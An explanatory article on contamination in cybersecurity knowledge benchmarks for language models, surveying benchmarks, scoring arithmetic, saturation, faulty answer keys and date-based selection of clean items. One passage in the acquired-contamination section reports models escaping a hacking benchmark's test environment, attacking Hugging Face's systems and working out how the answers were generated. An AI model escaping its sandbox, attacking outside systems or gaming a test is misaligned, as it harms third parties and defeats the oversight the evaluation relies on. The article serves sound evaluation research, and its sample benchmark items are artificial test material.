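# Choosing Uncontaminated Benchmarks of Cybersecurity Knowledge for Language Models

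## How cybersecurity knowledge is tested, and what contamination does to a score

A cybersecurity knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with reference answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each question, with its options and reference answer, is called an item. A score is evidence of security knowledge only if the model needed that knowledge to get it. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, and one that saw the items and answers during training can score well by recalling them. This is easy to suspect and hard to rule out, because most of these benchmarks are public and draw on public documents. The problem is usually called contamination, and it occurs when information about the answers reaches the model other than through the ability the benchmark measures.

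*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes a systematic study of contamination. The effect on most datasets was minimal. Where it looked larger, the GPT-3 team either left the result out or marked it with an asterisk.

### How developers train a model

Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the model adjusts its parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large and varied body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training comes last and uses far less data, mostly instructions with good answers, to teach the model to answer questions. Many developers now add a stage between the two, called mid-training, with more specialised material such as code or mathematics. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for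 any phase in between, normally smaller than pre-training and larger than post-training.

Olmo 3, a model family whose makers publish their data, is an example of how large training sets can be. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training and 100 billion of mid-training, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion. A benchmark of a few thousand questions is easy to miss in that much data, and for most commercial models, nobody outside the company can search the training data at all.

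Models specialised for security are trained the same way. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) mid-trained open Qwen models on synthetic text that another model had written from security records. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better.

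A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, no data entered training. An item is post-cutoff for that model if its content first appeared after that date. An older public item is exposed, meaning the model may have trained on it, though nobody has shown that it did. An item is leaked if direct evidence places it in the training data. A benchmark is clean for a model when there is good reason to think the model has not seen its items.

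### How a multiple-choice test works

Most knowledge benchmarks are multiple-choice. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which describes a security model, includes a typical prompt, in which the model must choose which of four things is not a classic security property: confidentiality, availability, correctness or integrity. The right answer is correctness. The model must reply with the word "Answer" and a letter. A script extracts the letter and compares it with the reference answer, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing among four options scores about 25%.

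That prompt is zero-shot, meaning the model sees only the question. In a few-shot prompt, the tester puts some solved questions of the same kind before the test question so that the model can pick up the format. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), or MMLU, the best-known general benchmark, covers 57 subjects, including computer security, and provides five such examples per subject, separate from its 14,079 test questions. The choice of prompt changes the score, so two scores are comparable only if the testers prompted in the same way. In the GPT-3 experiments, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often grew with the size of the model.

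Some security benchmarks ask for a label instead of offering multiple-choice options. The prompt describes a software flaw, and the model has to name the type of weakness behind it. The reference answers come from a handful of public catalogues.

### The public records behind the questions

A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability in one piece of software. The non-profit MITRE maintains the list with US government sponsorship, and MITRE or one of many authorised organisations assigns each identifier. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, by the US standards institute NIST, every entry must have a description that includes the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. NIST copies the entries into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), usually within an hour. Its analysts then add a weakness type, a severity score and a list of affected products to some of them.

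The weakness types come from CWE, a catalogue of kinds of mistake, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on October 28, has 956 weaknesses. NVD analysts choose from a subset of these, so a model that names a more precise weakness from outside the subset may be marked wrong even though it is correct.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a short string of ratings into a severity score from 0 to 10. In the current versions, a score of 9.0 or above is "critical". NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk. It also says that when a published vulnerability comes with no details, the analysts assume the worst case and give it a 10, which matters to anyone using these scores as an answer key.

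MITRE ATT&CK catalogues attackers' behaviour as tactics (what the attacker wants at a given stage) and techniques (how they get it). The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for corporate networks.

All of this is free to read, so benchmark authors like it and models have probably been trained on it. It also keeps changing. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the tactic "Defense Evasion" split into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". If an old item has "Defense Evasion" as its right answer, a model that answers from the current catalogue is now marked wrong, while one that has memorised the item is marked right. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would enrich only the CVEs that meet certain priority criteria. Many of the newest CVEs will therefore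 lack an NVD weakness type that a benchmark could use as the answer.

### What a baseline is for

A score of 62% means little without a baseline, such as another model's score on the same test or the same model's score before further training. Ovadia and colleagues used the second kind of baseline. Qwen3-32B averaged 54.6% across their security tests, and the version they trained from it averaged 63.2%. Their smaller model showed a larger gain, averaging 61.7% against 48.6% for Qwen3-8B, but that comparison is a little less exact because they trained the model from the pre-trained Qwen3-8B-Base, not from Qwen3-8B.

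The models may have learned the tests rather than security, because their training text grew out of the NVD, CWE and ATT&CK records that several of the tests also rely on. Ovadia and colleagues knew of this risk and removed overlapping records and matching text. They concede that paraphrased benchmark content could have slipped through, and call for time-split and private tests in future. Some of the gain is surely real, but we can't tell how much from the published numbers.

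### Five types of contamination

A model can have "seen the test" in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts them by which remedy fails against each. It first separates information that arrives during training from information that arrives during the test. Information from training can concern the item itself, the document behind the item, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern to which the item belongs. Information that arrives during the test is a separate type.

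Direct contamination, the familiar case, means that a test item and its answer are in the training data. This can happen when someone copies an MMLU security question onto a quiz site. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for nine MMLU questions per subject and found three of the nine Computer Security questions online with their correct answers. Nine questions are very few, and a search engine's index is not a training set, so this is evidence that the questions were exposed, but not that a model was trained on them. Rewording an item does not make it safe. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. The remedy is to keep the items private or remove them from the training data.

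That remedy does not prevent derivative contamination, in which the item never leaked but the document it came from is in the training data. Suppose a company writes a private question asking which CWE weakness lies behind a certain 2023 CVE. No model has been trained on the question, but any model trained on the NVD has been trained on the answer. Angulo and colleagues call this endemic to expert fields, including cybersecurity, because someone has to document the truth publicly before anyone can write a question about it. They propose tracking the sources of each item or writing items that no single document answers. Whether this kind of exposure should count against a test of *knowledge* is disputed, because they define prior access as contamination only when it bypasses the ability the test claims to measure.

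Even careful control of sources does not prevent temporal contamination. Suppose a question shows a vulnerability record exactly as it stood in March and asks whether attackers will go on to exploit the flaw. The March record does not contain the answer. But if the US government added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in May, and the model's training data runs to July, the model can remember what it is supposed to predict. A benchmark can avoid this by asking only about matters still unresolved at the model's training cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on 208 questions from outside security with known resolution dates. Models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that resolved before their cutoff. When only the 94 clean questions were used, the ranking changed considerably, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. Some of the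 accuracy gap may reflect differences in difficulty between the earlier and later questions, and a ranking based on 94 items is noisy. Still, every model with enough questions to test was more accurate on the earlier ones.

Writing new items after the cutoff does not remove distributional contamination, because the items can follow a template the model has practised so often that it can skip the reasoning. In a side experiment, Ovadia and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to train models to match CVE descriptions to CWE types. A model trained this way might answer "SQL injection" to a new description just because it contains the words "crafted query". To check for this, Angulo and colleagues propose that testers choose in advance changes that don't affect the required skill, such as new product names or an irrelevant extra clause, and report the score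 with and without them. A drop larger than chance would explain would be evidence of this contamination, though not proof.

Acquired contamination happens during the test. A model with web access can search for the CVE number in the question and find the NVD page that lists the weakness type. Precautions about training data do not prevent this, but it helps to cut network access, clear answers out of the test environment and read the transcripts afterwards. Even isolation can fail. Angulo and colleagues recount an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI models, with their safety classifiers off, escaped from the test environment of a hacking benchmark and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The models did not need to escape to get the answers, because within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generated them, a scheme recoverable from its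 published code. A multiple-choice test run without tools avoids this risk, but another team may run the same benchmark with a browser.

The scheme is hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders used it on 29 documents, their agreement was weak (a median of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and much of the disagreement was about when the acquired type applies. It works better as a checklist of what can go wrong, and its inventors have based a disclosure form on it.

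### The arithmetic of an inflated score

How far a leak moves a score depends on three quantities. Let c be the share of items that leaked, a the accuracy the model would have without exposure, and m its accuracy on leaked items. Then

observed score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

Suppose a model would score 70% on a benchmark it had never seen, but a fifth of the items have leaked into its training data and it gets 95% of those right. Its observed score is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.75, which is five points too high. On a 100-item benchmark, the standard error of a 70% score is about 4.6 points, so the inflation would not stand out.

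The inflation is c × (m − a), so it shrinks as a rises. A model that would score 90% anyway gains one point from the same leak. All else equal, contamination therefore raises the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, and it can reverse a ranking. The exposed model, at 75%, now ranks above an unexposed model that scores 73%.

Before-and-after comparisons can overstate or understate improvement. If the leak happens during the security training, those five points look like learning. If both versions had already seen the leaked fifth, a real improvement from 70% to 80% appears as a rise from 75% to 83%, two points less than the true gain.

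As long as seeing an item helps, the observed score cannot be lower than a, so it makes sense to treat results on public benchmarks as an upper bound, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises. Estimating a itself requires knowing which items leaked. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed sorting items by whether they appear word for word in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and scoring the two groups separately. However, widely copied questions may be easier to begin with, in which case the gap between the groups overstates the effect of the leak. The formula also fits distributional contamination poorly, because there is no separate set of leaked items and c therefore has no clear meaning.

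### Clean for one model, exposed for another

Whether a benchmark is uncontaminated depends on the model being tested. The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020 and MMLU in September, so GPT-3 cannot have trained on MMLU as published, while any model trained on later web text may have. However, some MMLU questions came from free practice material for professional exams, which GPT-3 could have trained on.

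How much of a security benchmark is newer than a model's training cutoff depends on the model. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests the steps in breaking into a system, covers 208 public CVEs and 83 vulnerabilities that are undisclosed or have no CVE. Between 94 and 219 of these are either newer than the cutoff or not public, depending on the model tested. The 83 count for every model, so 11 to 136 of the public CVEs are newer than the cutoff. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares three hacking benchmarks with the cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Cybench (August 2024) is older than both cutoffs, while BountyBench (May 2025) and CyberGym (June 2025) are newer, though all three are older than a 2026 cutoff.

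The risk that a public benchmark is contaminated therefore only grows with time. *Know2Guess* (2026) notes that no public test set can be proven absent from every training corpus. Further training has the same effect as switching to a newer model. If a team takes a model with a 2024 cutoff and trains it on security records from 2026, the cutoff moves, and items that were clean for the "before" score may be contaminated for the "after" score.

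## The cybersecurity knowledge benchmarks that exist

Most of the cybersecurity knowledge benchmarks in use today appeared between 2020 and 2025, and almost all are free to download, so nearly any of them may be in the data used to train a model in 2026. The origin of a benchmark's questions affects what a model could have seen in training and how far the reference answers can be trusted. The questions may be written by people, generated by a language model from textbooks and standards, or taken from vulnerability databases or certification exams.

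### Questions written by people

The oldest of these benchmarks is the 100-item Computer Security part of MMLU. Students gathered MMLU's questions from free online sources and left little documentation of how they did it. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 of the questions by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* and found that the sparse documentation makes errors hard to trace to a cause.

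WMDP-Cyber was made much more carefully. Academics and consultants wrote its four-option questions around the stages of an attack, from scouting a target to what an intruder does once inside, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it cost over $200,000, including companion sets on biology and chemistry. They built it to measure dangerous knowledge and to test unlearning, which means making a trained model forget a subject. This makes it an odd baseline for security knowledge, because a developer who tunes unlearning on WMDP exposes the model to the benchmark in a way that *lowers* the score. A low score may only mean that the developer suppressed the knowledge.

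The largest collection is *SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Tencent and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The team extracted 10,551 multiple-choice questions from real exams and reference books, then collected another 34,272, along with 3,087 short-answer questions, through a public question-writing contest. About 80% of the multiple-choice questions are in Chinese. In one of the English items, an organisation finds serious vulnerabilities in a server's file-transfer service during a risk assessment and shuts the service down. The model must classify this response as risk reduction, avoidance, transfer or acceptance. The answer is avoidance, because the organisation has given up the risky activity.

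Tencent's own model, Hunyuan-Turbo, had the best multiple-choice score in 2024, at 94.28%, ahead of GPT-4o at 90.99%. Tencent also built the test, and the published results don't show whether the questions could have reached the model's training data. The high score may instead reflect a strong model with good Chinese.

Five people built and cross-checked the 4,369 questions in *CS-Eval* over a month (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They adapted existing exam questions by hand and had GPT-4 write new ones from course materials, research papers and other texts. One question shows a short program with four marked positions and asks where to insert a check that stops users from reading another group's records. The answer is the last position, because the check reads a field of the retrieved record and so has to come after the code that confirms a record exists. Yu and colleagues also have GPT-4o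 rewrite questions regularly so that models gain no advantage from having trained on them, though this helps mainly against word-for-word recall.

### Questions a model wrote from books and standards

Writing thousands of questions by hand is slow, so several teams had a language model write them. For *CyberMetric*, for example, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) collected over 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers, cut them into chunks of 8,000 tokens, and had GPT-3.5 write ten questions from each chunk. A second model removed ungrammatical and irrelevant questions. Three more models then checked the answers, and human experts spent over 200 hours on the questions these models had flagged. The benchmark has sets of 10,000, 2,000, 500 and 80 questions, and experts fully validated only the two smallest.

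CyberMetric-80 is unusual in having human scores. Thirty volunteers took the test, which was meant to be taken without aids. Those with experience in security averaged 72%, beginners averaged 47%, and the best person scored 88.75%. Two beginners did suspiciously well, and 92% of their wrong answers matched those of GPT-3.5. They admitted using it, and Tihanyi and colleagues left them out of the averages.

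*SecQA* (Liu, 2023) is much smaller, with about 200 questions that GPT-4 wrote from a single textbook. It has two versions, the second harder than the first. SecEval, which Guancheng Li and colleagues released the same year, has 2,126 questions from textbooks, documentation and industry guides.

CSEBenchmark is the most ambitious benchmark of this kind. To build it, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, divided three public guides to what a security professional should learn into 345 points of knowledge. For each point, they found a suitable text and had GPT-4-Turbo write questions from it. In one question, the model must choose which extra measure would strengthen a system that uses local authentication (checking passwords itself). The options are SSL (encryption of the connection), centralised user management, cloud-based authentication and weaker passwords.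 The reference answer is SSL, but models often changed their answer when the order of the options changed.

Wang and colleagues guarded against such lucky guesses. They asked each question in four versions, with the correct answer under a different letter in each, and ran every version five times. A model got credit for a question only if it was right every time. GPT-4o scored highest of the twelve models, at 85.42%. This score can't be compared directly with one from a single run, which would normally be higher.

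Derivative contamination affects all of these benchmarks because their source texts are mostly public. CSEBenchmark has a further complication, because GPT-4-Turbo both wrote the test and took it. The model came fourth with 83.86%, and Wang and colleagues warn that this result may be circular.

### Questions from vulnerability databases

Many NVD records pair the description of a flaw with its CWE weakness type, so a benchmark maker can turn such a record into a question by hiding the weakness type.

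*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,000 vulnerabilities from 2024 and explains the task with an example from MITRE. The description of CVE-2018-15506 concerns a media program, BubbleUPnP, whose XML parser is open to an "XML External Entity" attack. It also lists what an attacker could do with the flaw, such as reading files, but consequences rarely reveal the type of weakness and can be ignored here. Searching CWE for the name of the attack leads to the answer, CWE-611, whose entry gives the same phrase as an alternative term.

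In this example a good text search would nearly be enough. Other descriptions are vaguer, and the model has to infer the weakness from a few words about symptoms.

CTIBench has four other tasks. The largest has 2,500 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o wrote mostly from ATT&CK and CWE pages (the published breakdown by source adds up to only 2,400). In another 1,000 items, the model must give a CVSS severity rating. In 60 more, it must name the ATT&CK techniques in a description of malware, and in the last 50 it must identify the group behind an attack from a report with the names removed. In 2024, GPT-4 had the best scores on both the multiple-choice questions (71%) and matching CVEs to weaknesses (72%).

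Much the same team made *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), which focuses on industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants and factories. They had GPT-4o write 2,036 multiple-choice questions from ATT&CK and CWE. A typical question asks which technique an operator counters by restricting registry permissions, and the wording nearly gives away the answer, "unauthorized registry modifications". GPT-4 scored 88.6% on the ATT&CK questions and 89.6% on the CWE ones.

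One of SECURE's six datasets works only for models that have not trained on CVE records from 2024. It consists of 466 true-or-false statements about 2024 CVEs, which the model sees without the records. Bhusal and colleagues had checked that none of the models they tested had trained on 2024 CVEs, so the correct response was for a model to say it didn't know. GPT-4 did so 87.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 8.4%. A model that has trained on the records can answer the statements correctly, but the scoring would count those answers as failures.

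CTIBench has aged in the same way, since its 2024 vulnerabilities were new then but can now appear in training data. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes AthenaBench, which extends CTIBench with fresh items from live databases. Newer question sets also draw on the same catalogues. *MITRE-SAGE* (2026) introduces MITRE-QA, a set of 3,000 question-answer pairs, many of them made by a script that fills templates with entries from ATT&CK, CWE and the NVD. Derivative contamination is still possible even though the questions are new.

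### Questions from certification exams

Professionals prove their knowledge by passing exams, and those exams are another source of questions. The main example is CyberCertBench. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, put together four sets:

- Cisco CCNx, with 200 questions on networking and its security
- Fortinet NSE, with 141 questions on configuring and running one vendor's security products
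- Fortinet ICS/SCADA, with 43 questions on industrial control systems in general
- ISA/IEC 62443, with 53 questions on a formal security standard for industrial systems

The team scraped the questions from public websites such as ExamTopics, not from the exam bodies. Users of these sites share what they remember from an exam or found difficult. The team removed duplicates and questions that need images, then checked every answer by hand and corrected or dropped the doubtful ones. For copyright reasons they don't publish the question text, but qualified researchers can ask for access.

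A medium-difficulty Cisco question asks for the short form of an IPv6 address (for example, 2001:0db8:0000:0000:0000:0000:0000:0001 becomes 2001:db8::1). A hard Fortinet question asks which routing rule takes precedence in a particular product.

CyberCertBench's text is not public, which keeps the edited questions out of future training data. But the original questions and their answers were on the open web before the benchmark existed, so models may have trained on them.

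The table gives the basic facts for all eleven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Makers | First public | Items | Writer of the items | Sources | Answers downloadable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Computer Security | Hendrycks and colleagues | Sept 2020 | 100 | People; students collected them | Free online material | Yes |
| SecEval | Guancheng Li and colleagues | 2023 | 2,126 | Language model | Textbooks, documentation, industry guides | Yes |
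| SecQA | Liu, Georgia Tech | Dec 2023 | About 200 | GPT-4 | One textbook | Yes |
| CyberMetric | Tihanyi and colleagues, Technology Innovation Institute and University of Oslo | Feb 2024 | 80, 500, 2,000 or 10,000 | GPT-3.5 | Standards, books, papers | Yes |
| WMDP-Cyber | Li and colleagues, led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mar 2024 | 1,987 | Experts | Experts' own models of an attack | Yes |
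| SECURE | Bhusal and colleagues, Rochester Institute of Technology and Argonne National Laboratory | May 2024 | 2,036 multiple-choice, plus about 2,000 in four other datasets | Mostly GPT-4o | ATT&CK, CWE, CVE, US government advisories | Yes |
| CTIBench | Alam and colleagues, Rochester Institute of Technology | June 2024 | 2,500 multiple-choice, plus 2,110 others | GPT-4o; database labels | ATT&CK, CWE, NVD, threat reports | Yes |
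| CS-Eval | Yu and colleagues | 2024 | 4,369 | People and GPT-4 | Courses, exams, papers | Dataset is public |
| SecBench | Jing and colleagues, Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University | Dec 2024 | 44,823 multiple-choice, 3,087 short-answer | People | Exams, books, a contest | Yes |
| CSEBenchmark | Wang and colleagues, Zhongguancun Laboratory and Tsinghua University | Apr 2025 | 11,050 | GPT-4-Turbo | Web pages, textbooks, official documentation | Yes |
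| CyberCertBench | Keppler and colleagues, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | Apr 2026 | 437 | Exam bodies, by way of users | Exam-preparation websites | On request only |

The older benchmarks are still in use. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a security model, lists CyberMetric, SecBench, MMLU Computer Security, SECURE and CTIBench among its tests.

### How 45 models did on CyberCertBench

Keppler and colleagues ran 45 models on their four sets and, for comparison, on MMLU Computer Security and CyberMetric-80. Each prompt included five solved examples. Some questions have several correct options, and a model had to pick exactly those. They used 80%, a typical pass mark for exams such as Cisco's, as the standard for human performance. No people took this test, so "expert level" here means a passing grade.

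| Test | Items | Lowest score | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-80 | 80 | 83.8% | 100.0% | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Cisco CCNx | 200 | 51.0% | 91.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| MMLU Computer Security | 100 | 68.0% | 91.0% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT OSS 120B |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | 43 | 53.5% | 88.4% | GPT-5, GPT OSS 120B, Mistral Small 3.1 |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | 32.1% | 81.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
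| Fortinet NSE | 141 | 36.9% | 62.4% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 |

The models did well on general knowledge and badly on the details of one vendor's products. No model came close to passing Fortinet NSE. Keppler and colleagues suspect that the web has much more text on general IT security than on proprietary products and formal standards.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the ISA/IEC 62443 test, with 81.1%, while the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 73.6%. We can conclude little from these results because the test has only 53 questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 43 correctly, would have failed with 42.

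The study didn't test whether the models had seen the exam websites in training. Large-scale recall looks unlikely on Fortinet NSE, where the best score was 62.4%, because models that had thoroughly memorised the websites would probably have scored higher. The 91.5% on the Cisco set could come from real knowledge, recall or both.

The newest models in the study date from late 2025. The leading models of December 2026 are considerably stronger and may well score higher than 62.4%.

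### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. This can happen without contamination, because strong models may answer nearly every question correctly on a test they have never seen.

CyberMetric-80 no longer separates models well. Keppler and colleagues report scores of 95% or more for 26 of 45 models. GPT-3.5, which wrote the questions, scored 95.0%, only two questions behind GPT-5 at 97.5%, though the models were released years apart. The small Qwen2.5 7B tied with GPT-5, while Qwen3 235B, a far larger and newer model in the same family, scored 91.2%.

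Such a test is nearly useless as a baseline for further training, because a model that starts at 97.5% can answer at most two more questions correctly.

MMLU Computer Security is a less clear case. Keppler and colleagues write that leading models approach or reach perfect scores on both general tests, but their own full results put the best MMLU score at 91.0%. Saturation doesn't require a score near 100%, though. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) relays a definition by Akhtar and colleagues, under which a benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and scores have hit a ceiling in practice. Their index compares a gap between the scores of the top five models with the standard error of that gap:

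saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = gap ÷ standard error of the gap

If the gap is twice its standard error, the index is about 0.02, which they class as low saturation. If the gap is half its standard error, the index is about 0.78, which is high.

On MMLU Computer Security, the top five models all scored between 89% and 91%. With 100 questions, the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about four points, so the test can't rank these models. The top five on Fortinet NSE are also within three points of each other, and the standard error of a difference is nearly six points. That test is too short to separate models of similar ability, but scores of about 62% leave room for improvement, so more questions of the same kind would fix the problem. Adding questions to CyberMetric-80 would do little unless they were also harder.

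Among the larger sets, SecBench left little room for improvement even in 2024, when the best multiple-choice score was 94.28%. CTIBench left more, with GPT-4 scoring about 70% on its two main accuracy tasks.

Keppler and colleagues tried to restore some difficulty with a "PRO" version of their exam sets. They gave every question to three small models, Ministral 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and dropped it if at least two answered correctly. This removed about half of the questions and left 91 from Cisco, 86 from Fortinet NSE, 29 from ISA/IEC 62443 and 14 from Fortinet ICS/SCADA. Scores fell for every model, only slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by 25 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and from 62% to 18% for Ministral 3B.

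Part of that pattern comes from how the questions were selected. Ministral 3B was used in the selection, so most of the remaining questions are ones it had already got wrong, and its sharp drop in score is weak evidence that they are hard. The drop for Qwen2.5 7B is better evidence because that model was not used in the selection. The selection also left only 14 questions on industrial control systems, so each one is worth about seven percentage points.

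Some researchers have stopped relying on knowledge questions for strong models. The cybersecurity part of *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses 39 practical hacking challenges from Cybench instead. Models get strong scores on question-and-answer benchmarks but can do poorly on practical tests. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) asked models to hunt for signs of an attack in open-ended evidence, and none passed. The best model met the standard on 5 of 13 attacker tactics, and four others met it on none. Readers often take a high knowledge score as evidence that a model can do security work, which the score was never meant to show.

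### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark can also fail as a baseline because its reference answers are wrong. Gema and colleagues rechecked 100 questions from each MMLU subject with the help of fourteen experts, and they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some have a wrong reference answer, some have several correct options or none, and others are too unclear to answer. The error rate reaches 57% in virology, where Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first when the ranking counted only error-free questions.

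Computer Security has only 100 test questions, so this recheck covers all of them, and a tester can drop those the experts flagged. If the subject's error rate is near the MMLU average, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 94% on the original version, and the 91% that the best models reach may be close to that limit.

Questions written by language models need even more checking. Human reviewers found problems in 1,726 (15%) of the 11,468 questions that Wang and colleagues had generated for CSEBenchmark. The reference answer was wrong in 384 questions, 298 had more than one correct option, and 149 had no correct option. The team repaired 1,308 questions and deleted the rest. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2 to 3% of the questions in CyberMetric-10000, or 200 to 300, are still faulty.

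Some of the faults in CyberMetric came from its source documents. A few respected sources contained mistakes, and other answers had gone out of date. The answer to one question, about the most widely used web server, changed from Apache in 2015 to Nginx by 2024. Password advice has changed too. Many older guidelines require a new password every 30 days, while NIST now advises against routine changes. A model trained mostly on old text will give the old answer, which will be marked correct if the answer key is also old.

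Wrong keys hurt strong models most. Let w be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's true accuracy, and g how often its answer happens to match the wrong key. Then

observed score = (1 − w) × a + w × g

Suppose 6.5% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model's errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options. A model with a true accuracy of 95% then scores about 89%, while one with a true accuracy of 50% scores about 48%, so the gap between them shrinks from 45 points to about 41. Contamination also tends to shrink the gap.

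It isn't always obvious that an answer key is wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page shows how five models answered individual items, including some that every model missed. One asks for the ATT&CK number of "System Information Discovery". ATT&CK has two techniques with that name, T1082 for corporate networks and T1426 for mobile devices. The wording fits both, but only T1426 is among the options. Another item asks which strategy creates a list of permitted inputs. The reference answer, which none of the five models chose, is "Assume all input is malicious". This makes sense only to someone who remembers that CWE uses those words to introduce its advice on accepting known good input.

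Items like these reward a model for having read the source page closely, or for having seen the item itself. They also tend to remain when a test is filtered to make it harder. A filter like the one behind the PRO sets keeps the questions that small models are marked wrong on, which include most questions with a wrong answer key. If 5% of the original 437 exam questions (about 22) had wrong keys, they could make up a tenth of the 220 that remain. Keppler and colleagues checked their answers by hand before filtering, which lowers the risk, but they acknowledge that some errors may remain.

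Errors in a benchmark's answer key can help reveal contamination. A model that knows the subject should score poorly on questions with a wrong reference answer, because its correct answers will be marked wrong. Gema and colleagues found that in two MMLU subjects, professional law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions than on the sound ones. They take this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the test.

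## Using questions newer than the model's training data

There is a strong case for judging a benchmark by its date, because a model cannot have memorised text written after its training data was collected.

The check needs only the question's publication date and the model's training cutoff, both normally public, so a sceptical reader can repeat it in a few minutes without access to the training data. It also rules out paraphrases and translations, which a search of the training data for the benchmark's wording can miss, because they can't be older than the first publication. If the NVD record behind a question is also newer than the model's data, the model was trained on neither the record nor the question, which rules out both derivative and direct contamination.

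Security suits this method better than most subjects because new public records appear every day, many with a reference answer attached. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) took 2,000 vulnerability records from the first seven months of 2025, more than nine a day, after removing duplicates and very short descriptions.

### The date check, step by step

1. List every model in the comparison by its exact version, and record the training cutoff that its developer documents.
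2. Take the latest of those cutoffs, so that all the models answer the same questions.
3. Add a buffer, such as 30 days, in case a developer rounded the cutoff or stated it loosely. The result is the eligibility date.
4. Date every item by the first publication of its content, not by the release of the benchmark.
5. Classify the items. Those from after the eligibility date are post-cutoff, and those from before the cutoff are exposed. Leave out anything in between and anything without a reliable date.

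Step 4 takes the most care because the year in a CVE number may be the year someone reserved the number, and a fix can be in a public code repository for weeks before the CVE record appears. The safe choice is the earliest date on which any information about the vulnerability, including its fix, was public.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, followed much the same steps in a comparison of coding agents. The study isn't about security, but the arithmetic carries over. It covered four models, and the latest cutoff that applied was that of Claude Opus 4.8, 31 January 2026. Thirty days later is 2 March 2026. All 77 programming-contest problems in the test suite first appeared after that date. (The other 179 tasks came from private company code, so their protection did not depend on the date.)

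Arjmandi put the cutoffs in a machine-readable list and froze it on 24 June 2026, before any scored run, which prevented a tester from moving the date after seeing the scores to choose which items count. The list also includes a warning about models with similar names. The study used Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a cutoff in March 2026, which is past the eligibility date. If the provider had served that model without notice, the check would have been worthless, so a script confirmed the identity of the served model before every scored phase. The script also asked the models for their cutoffs, but DeepSeek's answer varied between attempts (July 2023, October 2023, July 2024), and Arjmandi treated such answers as advisory only.

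The dates rule out only documented exposure to the contest problems, and how far to trust the documents is a separate dispute. Uncontaminated questions can also be too easy. GPT-5.5 solved all 19 contest problems in the main comparison, so those problems were saturated from the start.

Many developers give only a month for a model's training cutoff. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort the 40 Linux and Windows CVEs in their test, KEX-bench, into exposed and post-cutoff groups for each model. If the cutoff is only a month, they leave out every CVE published that month. With a cutoff of "May 2025", a CVE from 30 April is exposed, one from 1 June is post-cutoff, and one from 14 May is left out. If the cutoff is a specific day, they count a CVE published on that day as exposed. They did not classify the CVEs for one model, Kimi K2.5,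 because they found no cutoff from its developer.

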